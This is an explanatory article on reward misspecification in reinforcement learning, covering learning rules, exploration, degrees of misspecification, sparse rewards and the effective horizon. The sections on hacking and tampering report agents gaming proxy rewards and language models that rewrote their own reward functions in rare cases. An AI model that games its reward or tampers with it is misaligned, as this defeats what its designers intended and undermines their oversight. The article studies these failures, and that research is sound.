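# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning: slow learning and undesired behaviour from poorly designed rewards

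## How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step or at the end of an attempt, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. Engineers train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models this way. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it can learn what the designer wants only through the reward function. A poorly designed reward function can make learning slow or impossible, or produce an agent that scores well by doing something the designer didn't want.

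### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which grew out of operations research in the 1950s. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates it with a gridworld, a toy environment of cells, in this case five in a column. The attempt ends when the agent enters the top or bottom cell. Cells 1, 2 and 3 are the three in between, from top to bottom.

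The agent's state is the cell it occupies, and it has two actions, up and down. A transition is the move from one state to the next. In this column the moves always succeed, but in general an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each possible next state $s'$ with some probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward function $R(s,a)$ is 1 for entering the bottom cell, which is the goal, and 0 otherwise.

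The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over the attempt, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts in cell 1 and walks straight down collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. If it takes two extra steps on the way, the return drops to about 0.66.

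A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The value of cell 1 is 0.81 if the agent always goes down, but only about 0.17 if it tosses a coin to choose its action in every cell. The Q-function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. A star marks the values under the best possible policy. For the column, these values are as follows.

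| Move | $Q^*$ at $\gamma = 0$ | $Q^*$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ | $Q^*$ at $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1, down | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Cell 2, up | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Cell 2, down | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Cell 3, up | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Cell 3, down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\gamma = 0$ only the last step before the goal has any value, so an agent in cell 1 has no reason to prefer either direction. At $\gamma = 1$ the agent has no reason to hurry, because both moves are worth the same in cells 2 and 3 if it can turn round and reach the goal later. Only the middle setting favours the short route everywhere. The discount factor is therefore part of what the designer specifies.

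The numbers in the table fit together through the Bellman equation. In words, the best return an action can lead to equals the reward it earns at once plus the discounted best return from wherever it leads. In symbols, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over possible next states:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

For the move down from cell 2 this gives $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. An agent with the whole table could act perfectly by picking the action with the highest entry in each state. A learner starts without the table and usually doesn't know the transitions either.

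### Two families of learning rule

Value learning estimates the table from experience. Its best-known form, Q-learning, starts from arbitrary estimates and, after every step, moves one of them a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose every estimate starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent walks straight down from cell 1. On the first attempt, only the estimate for the last move, down from cell 3, changes, rising to 0.5. On the second, the estimate for going down from cell 2 rises to 0.225 because the estimate for cell 3 is now above 0. On the third, the estimate for going down from cell 1 rises to about 0.10. The reward's effect reaches one cell further back on each attempt, so a distant reward takes many successful attempts to affect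 the estimate for the first move.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent makes a batch of attempts, and the algorithm then changes the network's parameters so that actions which scored above average become more likely and actions which scored below average become less likely. The size of the push depends on the advantage, the gap between an action's return and the average from that state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) typically trains a second network to estimate that average, and it caps how much a single batch can change the probability of an action. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training a mathematics model, drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

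$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two answers out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An answer's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others in its group, so engineers often run GRPO with many more samples per question than other methods use, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

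### Exploration and the cost of experience

Both kinds of rule use only rewards that the agent has received. A reward function may give a high reward for some excellent behaviour, but if the agent never tries that behaviour, that reward never enters an update. The agent therefore has to explore, which means trying actions that don't currently look best.

In the column, an agent that moves at random from cell 1 reaches the goal in one attempt out of four. With 99 middle cells instead of three, it would get there in one attempt out of a hundred. A small reward elsewhere can also keep the agent from the goal. Suppose the top cell gave a reward of 0.1. An agent that found this reward first, and from then on always took the action with the highest estimate, would keep going up and never find the goal.

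A common remedy is the ε-greedy rule. With a small probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimate. This guarantees that it keeps trying every action, but not that it does so at a useful rate. With ε at 0.1, an agent whose estimates are highest for going up in all three cells takes each step down with probability 0.05. Starting from cell 1, it reaches the goal about once in 7,240 attempts. More elaborate methods add a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, which makes the search less haphazard.

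Policy gradient methods explore mainly through the randomness of the policy itself, and they face the same limit. If a language model answers a hard question wrongly in all eight attempts, no answer earns an above-average reward, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

An algorithm's sample complexity is the amount of experience it needs to reach a good policy, and an algorithm that needs a lot is sample-inefficient. The Atari 100k benchmark tests sample efficiency by limiting an agent to 100,000 interactions with each of 26 old video games. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), this is 1.85 hours of play per game, about what a person needs to become reasonably good.

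With 100,000 interactions per game, an agent in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) averaged 1,204.5 points on Alien, where random play gets 184.8 and the human reference score is 7,128. That is about 15 per cent of the way from the random score to the human one. On Amidar, the same calculation gives 16 per cent. Agents do much better on some other games, so these two results show how slow learning can be but don't represent the whole benchmark. The older standard for Atari training, which *Counteractive RL* (2026) also uses, is 50 million interactions per game, which is 500 times as much experience and equals more than five weeks of non-stop play.

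Simulating five weeks of play mostly takes computing time, but a physical robot would need the full five weeks and would probably break some parts. A reward function that helps the agent find good behaviour sooner is therefore very valuable, so designers have reason to consider how quickly an agent can learn from a reward as well as whether the reward is correct.

### The two jobs of a reward function

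A reward function defines which behaviour counts as good and guides the learner towards that behaviour. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) call these roles evaluation and guidance in *Strong Mitigation*, and point out that conventional reinforcement learning uses a single function for both.

An earlier experiment shows how much the two can differ. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) put a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid whose rows were dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designers wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the reward that exactly matched their goal was 1 per worm. The bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it could not see the worm until it reached the worm's square, and it kept no record of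 which corridors it had just checked.

With the exact reward, the bird ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, compared with one every 167 steps when it moved randomly. It probably kept returning to the spot where it had last eaten, the one place where the next worm could not be. Sorg and colleagues then searched for a better reward function and found one that put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions the bird had not taken recently in its current cell. With this reward, it ate a worm every 13 steps. An agent that could keep track of the corridors it had checked ate one every nine steps.

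The second function is wrong as a definition of what the designers wanted, since it mostly rewards novelty, but as guidance for this bird it was thousands of times better than the correct one. The advantage came from the bird's limitations. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Once it could plan eight steps, enough to foresee a meal from anywhere in the grid, no substitute could beat the correct reward. Bratman and colleagues give the general result that a separate guiding reward helps only agents that are limited in some way. Practically every agent is, so such rewards could often help, but finding a good one is harder. Sorg and colleagues did it by running many candidates in simulation and counting the worms eaten, which requires a designer who can measure exactly what they want.

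The true reward is a function that would score behaviour exactly as the designer intends. For many tasks nobody can write it down or measure it, so the designer trains the agent on a proxy reward, a stand-in that is easier to measure, easier to learn from, or both.

Training language models on mathematics is an example of the first motive. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a verifier, a program that checks answers, gives a reward of 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This check takes little compute, so a designer can run it on millions of attempts. But if the designer wants sound reasoning, the check is only a proxy, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. The bird's taste for novelty is an example of the second motive.

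A reward function is misspecified if it ranks some policies differently from the true reward. Even one that ranks every policy correctly may give the learner almost no guidance, and fixing either fault can cause the other. In the column, the single reward at the goal favours the right policy but gives no guidance to an agent that hasn't reached it yet. A bonus of 0.25 for each entry into cell 3, a simple case of reward shaping, would give the agent a reward it could find sooner. But with $\gamma$ at 0.9, an agent in cell 3 would then earn a discounted return of about 1.18 by moving between cells 2 and 3 for ever and only 1 by entering the goal, so the best policy would be never to finish. Removing the bonus would bring back the slow search. Can a designer make a reward easier to learn from without changing which behaviour it favours, or correct the behaviour it favours without slowing learning?

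## What makes a reward function misspecified

Two reward functions favour the same behaviour when they rank policies in the same order. A proxy is misspecified if it ranks even one pair of policies differently from the intended reward. The size of the rewards does not determine this, since multiplying every reward by ten changes every return but leaves the order the same.

Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $\tilde J(\pi)$ for its expected return under the proxy. The clearest fault is a pair of policies that change places:

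$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde J(\pi) > \tilde J(\pi')$$

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen and collects a reward for each room. Suppose the owner values the rooms equally, but the robot's reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. The owner's and the robot's reward functions are not hackable, because they never rank two policies in opposite orders. But a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom scores 2 whether or not it also cleans the kitchen, so it has no incentive to clean the kitchen. The rankings therefore also differ when the robot's reward function scores two policies equally and the owner prefers one of them.

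*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead identifies misspecification by looking for states and actions where the proxy reward far exceeds the true one. By that measure, the tenfold reward is badly misspecified, although an agent trained on it would behave perfectly. A small gap can also cause serious harm, as the bonus of 0.25 did in the column.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, say that a reward function should rank trajectories (single attempts at a task) in the same order as a person would. This standard is practical because people can compare two car journeys more easily than two styles of driving, but a reward function that meets it can still misrank options whose outcomes depend on chance. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and a proxy gives them 0, 2 and 3. The proxy puts the outcomes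 in the right order, but it ranks the middle outcome above an even chance of the other two (2 against 1.5), while the true reward ranks it below (1 against 1.5).

### Three degrees of misspecification

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy fails the ranking test when the comparison covers all possible policies, so it matters how badly a proxy fails. Suppose the cleaning robot's true rewards are now 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, while the proxy gives 1 for each. Both reward functions rank cleaning the whole house first. The only outright reversal is that the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone (2 against 1), although the kitchen has the higher true reward (3 against 2.5). This is the mildest degree of misspecification, in which the best policy is right but some others are in the wrong order. *Misspecification in Inverse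 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise treats having the same best policies and having the same full ordering as separate standards. The order of the other policies matters because learners often stop short of the best one. Halfway through training, this robot could switch from the kitchen to the other two rooms, which would raise its proxy reward but lower its true reward.

Now suppose the battery lasts long enough to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms, but not all three. The reward function hasn't changed, but its best policy is now to clean the attic and bedroom, even though the owner would be better off with a clean kitchen. The severity of a misspecification therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on the reward.

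Whether training on this proxy does harm depends on the robot's starting policy. If the robot was idle, its true return rises from 0 to 2.5, but if it already cleaned the kitchen when it left the factory, its true return falls from 3 to 2.5. The second case is the most serious degree of misspecification, in which the proxy's best policy is worse than the policy the designer started with. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the term reward hacking only when true return falls below that of the starting policy. They also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the starting policy visits. Without this requirement, a reward function with every sign reversed would count as a hacked proxy, even though nobody would have chosen it as a proxy.

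They tested the definition in five simulated tasks where the proxy met that requirement. The table gives the median true return over five training runs. Higher is better, and numbers in different rows are not comparable.

| Task | Starting policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
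| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy made results worse in every task, and about 25 times worse in traffic control. The language model row needs some caution because the "true" reward there was a larger reward model used in place of human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on this larger model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

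A proxy reward function can be nearly right and still lead to the worst available policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a task with three states in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The waiting state gives a reward of 0, the preparation state gives a reward of −1 per step, and the goal state gives a large reward $M$. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. From the preparation state it can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it returns to waiting.

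With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer knows that preparation leads to the goal, and so sets the reward for each step spent there to 5 instead of −1. The full cycle now earns 1.03 per step, but staying in preparation forever earns 5 per step. The best policy under this proxy has a true reward of −1 per step, which is the lowest possible and worse than doing nothing.

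The designer has confused reward with value. Preparation has high value because of what it leads to, but the designer has rewarded it as if it were good in itself. Marklund and colleagues show that the same confusion can arise when a reward model is learned from human choices. People may choose between short clips partly by judging where each one is heading. If the learning method treats those choices as judgements of only what the clips contain, the model can learn the value function instead of the reward.

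### Wrong weights, wrong concept or wrong scope

The degrees describe how much damage a proxy can do. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) instead sorts proxies by the kind of error they contain, using the example of a city that wants to manage its traffic.

*Misweighting* means the proxy measures the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. The city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, which reduces carbon emissions. If the penalty for acceleration is too small, the agent burns too much fuel to save a few seconds.

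Pan and colleagues call a misspecification *ontological* when the proxy reward measures a different concept from the one the designer cares about. For example, a designer who wants to shorten commutes might reasonably reward average speed. Nine cars at 100 kilometres an hour and one standing still average 90, which scores higher than ten cars at 85, even though the stationary car never arrives. In their simulation, larger networks learned to hold cars on a slip road because this raised the average speed.

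A proxy has the wrong *scope* when it measures the right thing in too few places or over too short a time. A city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

These categories overlap. One proxy in the study, for managing an epidemic, leaves out the political cost of restrictions. Pan and colleagues class this as a wrong concept, but it could equally be described as giving that cost a weight of zero. The categories are still useful because they call for different fixes. Shi and Knox fit the weights of a reward function by asking a person to choose between hypothetical outcomes, which can correct a misweighting. Changing the weights can't fix a reward that contains only average speed, and a reward that ignores a city's local streets needs data from more sensors.

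### When the designer is wrong about the world

All of this assumes that there is a true reward to compare against. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, start instead from what the user expects to happen. In their framework, an expectation is a condition on how often the agent visits certain states, such as never entering the flower bed. The user has a mental picture of the agent and its surroundings and chooses a reward function that would make the agent meet every expectation if that picture were accurate. The reward is misspecified if any of its optimal policies breaks an expectation in the real world.

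Suppose an agent can press switch A or switch B. A leads to an unsafe end state and B to a safe one, but the user believes the reverse. The user would therefore accept only a reward function that favours A, and would reject one that rewards pressing B. Because no reward function both satisfies the user and leads the agent to the safe state, Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it no longer makes sense to talk about a true reward.

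That conclusion depends on a detail of the example. The agent cannot act once it reaches an end state, and the model assigns rewards only to actions taken in a state, so the user can reward pressing a switch but not arriving in the safe state. If the user could reward arriving there, the same reward function would work in both the imagined world and the real one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines the true reward over outcomes alone, which would keep it correct despite the user's mistake. The example is therefore stronger evidence against asking users to write or approve a reward function than against the idea that a true one exists. People often reward means, as Marklund's designer did, and how well those rewards work depends on how accurate their beliefs about the world are.

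The framework also explains why a sensible person writes a bad reward. The user may be wrong about the world, about what the agent will do with the reward, or about whether a given policy meets an expectation. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may not have foreseen that drivers would switch to other roads.

One possible remedy is to ask users directly what they expect. Mechergui and Sreedharan's program asks the user, for example, whether it needs to avoid a particular state. On 11-by-11 grids with a movable walkway that the user did not know about, it asked about 14 questions on average and violated none of the user's expectations. A simplified version of an older method, which infers a single reward function, violated 3.6 on average. The program started with an accurate description of the user's mistaken beliefs, which a real system would have to find out.

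Only optimal policies count under this definition, so it is more lenient than the ranking test. If the owner of the cleaning robot expects a clean house and the battery is large enough, a reward of 1 for every room is not misspecified. The definition is reasonable for a planner that always finds the best policy, but less so for a learner that may end up with a different one.

### Hacking, tampering and learning the wrong lesson

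Misspecification is a fault in the reward function, while reward hacking is a behaviour of the agent. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute this behaviour to the specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so a misspecified reward can work well for years and then fail when someone improves the algorithm.

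Papers use the term "reward hacking" differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into cases where the scoring rule is flawed and cases where the agent exploits a bug in its environment. It acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, because the rule and the environment together define the task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for behaviour during training and "specification gaming" for similar behaviour after deployment.

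Tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with an agent that pushes objects around a grid and earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and −1 for each rock. If a programmer mistakenly gave rocks a positive reward, an agent that collected rocks would be following a misspecified reward. If the agent changed the program so that rocks earned points, it would be tampering with the reward function. It could also tamper with the function's input, for instance by making rocks look like diamonds to a sensor.

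Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking, since a reward function could in principle penalise it. The distinction between tampering and other reward hacking still matters in practice, because a better reward function is no help if the agent can rewrite it. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. According to the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to do so, in under 1 per cent of cases. Further training reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. The review adds that such an artificial series of tasks may not arise naturally.

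In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training it had an expert partner that always knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while its reward became increasingly negative. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This loss of competence did less harm than competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

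A designer can tell this apart from misspecification by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. Behaviour that exploits a misspecified reward gets a high score, but following the wrong partner gets a low one, so the reward function is not at fault in that case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in the same system.

The remedy for misgeneralisation is usually more varied training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the problem to training levels in which two goals cannot be told apart. If the cheese in a maze is always in the corner, an agent that learns to go to the corner earns as much reward as one that learns to find cheese. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent trained on attempts of 25 steps kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters. Agents trained on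 attempts of 100 steps under the same rewards switched to collecting apples, as intended. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so in their broad usage the short attempts were also a specification error.

### Two agents in the same pit

Under-training is harder to recognise, because an agent that has not yet found the best policy can behave exactly like one that has found the best policy for a bad reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives a small example that allows an exact check. An agent starts in the top left corner of a five-by-five grid. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal in the opposite corner, −10 for entering either of two pits, and −0.1 for every other step. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the attempt. The shortest route to the goal is eight steps, and the shortest to a pit is four.

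Students can edit the rewards. If they set the pit reward to $R$, then with $\gamma = 0.95$ the direct route to the pit returns

$$-0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) + 0.95^3 R \approx -0.285 + 0.857R$$

The route to the goal returns 6.38, so the pit becomes the better choice once $R$ exceeds about 7.77. At $R = 20$, the pit returns 16.86, and the agent learned to head for it in all ten training runs, correctly optimising a misspecified reward.

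At $R = 5$ the pit returns only 4.0, so the best policy still goes to the goal. But the agent ended up in the pit in all ten runs here too. The pit is closer and ends the attempt, so the agent rarely got far enough to find the goal. Jueng at first mistook this for reward hacking but now classifies it as a failure of exploration.

That diagnosis is right about the best policy but slightly understates the problem with the reward. With the original penalty of 10, falling straight into the pit returns −8.86, while wandering forever returns −2. With a pit reward of 5, falling in returns 4.0 and wandering still returns −2. The edit therefore reversed the order of two policies, which makes it a misspecification of the mildest degree. This reversal trapped the learner, whereas Q-learning found the way to the goal with the original rewards.

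Each cause needs a different fix. At $R = 5$, more exploration should eventually lead the agent to the goal, but at $R = 20$ it would only confirm that the pit yields the most reward, so the designer has to change the reward. In a larger task nobody can compute the best policy, but a designer can often produce one example of the intended behaviour and score it with the proxy. If the example scores higher than the agent's behaviour, the agent has not learned enough, and if it scores lower, the reward favours the wrong behaviour.

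### Faithful rewards that teach too little

A reward's faithfulness is separate from how quickly an agent can learn from it. In the table below, "quick" means that an ordinary learner soon finds the behaviour that receives the most reward.

| | Quick to learn from | Slow to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A penalty of 1 per step in a maze that ends only at the exit, if the designer wants the fewest steps | A reward of 1 per worm for the bird that could not remember which corridors it had checked |
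| **Unfaithful** | A reward of 20 for falling into a pit | A game score that a player can alter through an obscure bug |

In a maze, penalising each step speeds up learning because the moves the agent has tried start to look worse than those it has not, which pushes it to explore. A reward at the exit has no effect until the agent first gets there. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) reports that penalising each step led to faster learning than rewarding the goal. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of reward functions that agents learn from quickly and that lead to suitable trade-offs between reaching good states and avoiding bad ones. A reward function can therefore express the intended behaviour and still be quick to learn from, at least in some tasks.

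Everitt and colleagues cite a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score. An ordinary learner is very unlikely to find the sequence by chance, so slow learning protects the designer in this case.

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses specification broadly to mean that a reward must both capture what people intend and let the agent learn efficiently. Under this definition, a faithful reward that an agent cannot learn from is also misspecified. The case for this definition is that a designer writes a reward function to obtain some behaviour, so the reward has failed if that behaviour never appears.

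But the narrower usage is more informative, because the faults have different remedies. A reward that puts two policies in the wrong order is faulty for any learner that can carry them out. Slow learning depends on the learner. The exact reward that did not work for the forgetful bird worked well for an agent that could keep track of the corridors. A reward that is faithful but too hard for an agent is better called badly designed for that agent, and the designer can change either the reward or the agent.

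## Correct rewards that are too rare or misleading to learn from

An agent might have to choose between two actions at each of twenty steps, with a reward of 1 for one sequence of actions and 0 for every other sequence. This reward specifies the task perfectly, but it is sparse, or zero almost everywhere. There are $2^{20}$ sequences, so an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in 1.05 million attempts. Until its first success, every attempt earns 0, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

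Now suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each correct step until its first mistake. It can try both actions at the first step, keep the one that earns the reward, and do the same at each later step. At two attempts per step, it needs 40 attempts. The best sequence is the same under both reward functions, but this one makes the search about 26,000 times shorter.

### The worst case

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove how bad this search can get. For a deterministic task with $A$ actions and $T$ steps per attempt, let $N$ be the number of steps that the best possible algorithm needs for an even chance of finding the best policy. In the hardest case,

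$$T\left(\lceil A^T/2\rceil - 1\right) \le N \le T\,\lceil A^T/2\rceil$$

The upper limit comes from trying sequences in random order without repeating any, since trying half of them gives an even chance of finding the reward. The lower limit comes from considering $A^T$ versions of the task that differ only in which sequence earns the reward. Each failed attempt rules out one version and gives no information about the rest, so no algorithm can do much better than trying the sequences one by one. The twenty-step task needs about 10.5 million steps, and a forty-step task needs about 22 trillion.

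This worst case assumes that every sequence leads to a different state. When many sequences lead to the same states, an agent can save effort by keeping track of what it has tried. The R-MAX algorithm treats every untried action as if it earned the highest possible reward, which leads the agent to try them all. In a deterministic task with $S$ states, R-MAX needs at most $S \times A \times T$ steps.

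Sparse rewards are hardest for agents that search at random, as most of the agents that engineers train do. One example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for its scarce rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues used the first six seconds of the game, divided into 15 steps with 18 possible actions each. There are about 8,470 reachable states, so R-MAX would need at most 2.3 million steps to find the best policy. PPO and DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, explore largely at random, and neither found the best policy in 5 million steps.

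### The effective horizon

Random search still works in many tasks, and the worst-case bound cannot explain why. To find out, Laidlaw and colleagues studied a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which chooses actions one step at a time.

At the first step, GORP lists every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions. For each sequence it makes $m$ attempts, in which it takes those $k$ actions and then acts at random until the episode ends. It averages the returns for each sequence and permanently adopts the first action of the sequence with the highest average. It then repeats the procedure at the second step.

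There are $T$ decisions to make. Each requires $m$ attempts for each of $A^k$ sequences, and every attempt lasts $T$ steps, so the total is $T^2A^km$ steps. Writing $m$ as a power of $A$ combines the last two factors into one:

$$T^2A^k m = T^2A^{H}, \qquad H = k + \log_A m$$

The effective horizon $H$ is the smallest value of $k + \log_A m$ for which GORP has at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It replaces the full length $T$ in the exponent, so a task with a long $T$ can still be easy if $H$ is small. Roughly, $k$ is how many steps the agent must search exhaustively, and $\log_A m$ reflects how many random attempts it needs to tell good actions from bad ones.

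Laidlaw and colleagues compare three ways of rewarding the same task. The table below applies this comparison to the twenty-step example. The delayed reward gives the same total as the dense one, but only at the end of the attempt.

| Reward | Average return after the right first action | Average return after the wrong one | Effective horizon | Steps GORP needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 1 for the full sequence | 0.000002 | 0 | about 20 | about 420 million |
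| Dense: 1 for each correct step until a mistake | about 2 | 0 | 1 | 800 |
| Delayed: the dense total, paid at the end | about 2 | 0 | 1 | 800 |

The averages assume that the agent acts at random after its first action. With the sparse reward, the correct first action leads to success only once in $2^{19}$ attempts, so GORP needs a huge number of attempts to distinguish that action from the others. GORP even does worse than exhaustive search, because it searches again at every step.

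An approximate bound shows what makes the difference. Let $Q$ be the average return after the right action, $\Delta$ its lead over the next best action and $V^*$ the best possible return. Ignoring smaller terms,

$$H \lesssim k + \log_A\frac{Q\,V^*}{\Delta^2}$$

With $k = 1$, the sparse reward has $Q = \Delta = 1/2^{19}$ and $V^* = 1$, which gives $H \approx 1 + 19 = 20$. The dense reward has $Q$ and $\Delta$ of about 2 and $V^* = 20$, which gives $H \approx 4$. That is looser than the exact value of 1 but far below 20.

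Delaying the reward does not change these averages. An agent that starts correctly still earns more on average than one that starts wrongly, even if it plays the rest at random. A late reward is therefore not necessarily hard to learn from, although delay can slow some learners, such as the Q-learning agent in the column. Any agent that relies on random search will struggle if the reward almost never arrives.

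### A test on 155 environments

Calculating $H$ for a real game requires knowing every state the player can reach and what every action does there. Laidlaw and colleagues built tables of this information for 155 deterministic environments and published them as a dataset called BRIDGE. It contains 67 environments from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of gridworlds. Each attempt lasts between 10 and 200 steps, because longer ones would often have made the tables too large.

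They then trained PPO and DQN on each environment for up to 5 million steps. PPO found the best policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. The table below compares several predictions with the number of steps each algorithm needed. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted order of difficulty was exactly right.

| Prediction | Rank correlation with PPO | Rank correlation with DQN | Typical error for PPO |
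|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion-fold |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000-fold |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31-fold |
| Steps the other algorithm needed | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3-fold |

The planning window is an older measure of how far an agent must plan if it ignores all later rewards. By this measure, the delayed reward in the twenty-step task is no easier than the sparse one. The effective horizon predicts the results of both PPO and DQN better, which supports the distinction between delay and sparsity. Its ranking of the environments matches each algorithm's results about as closely as the two algorithms' results match each other, even though PPO and DQN work quite differently from GORP.

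The correlations include only environments that the algorithm solved. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether the effective horizon could predict if PPO would succeed at all. With the best cut-off, its predictions were correct 86 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always predicting success. The effective horizon therefore improves prediction, but by less than the correlations suggest.

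The Atari game Freeway can be learned in far fewer steps than the worst-case bound. For the game's first 50 steps, that bound is about $10^{25}$ training steps, but PPO and DQN both solved the task in under 1.5 million. Its effective horizon is at most 10.2.

### Predicting the effect of a better reward

A designer usually has one task and wants to know whether changing the reward, typically by rewarding progress towards the goal, would speed up training. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid environments with added rewards for getting closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. They then compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change.

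The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. These correlations are modest, although the paper describes the predictions as accurate. Squaring them suggests that the predictions account for about 23 per cent of the variation for PPO and 12 per cent for DQN. The planning window had a higher correlation for DQN, at 0.70, but a lower one for PPO, at 0.20.

The predictions were also poor estimates of the size of the change. For PPO they were typically off by a factor of 2.4, while predicting no change would have been off by a factor of 1.3. For DQN the factors were 12 and 1.9. A designer could use the effective horizon to help choose which rewards to try first, but not to estimate how much time those rewards would save.

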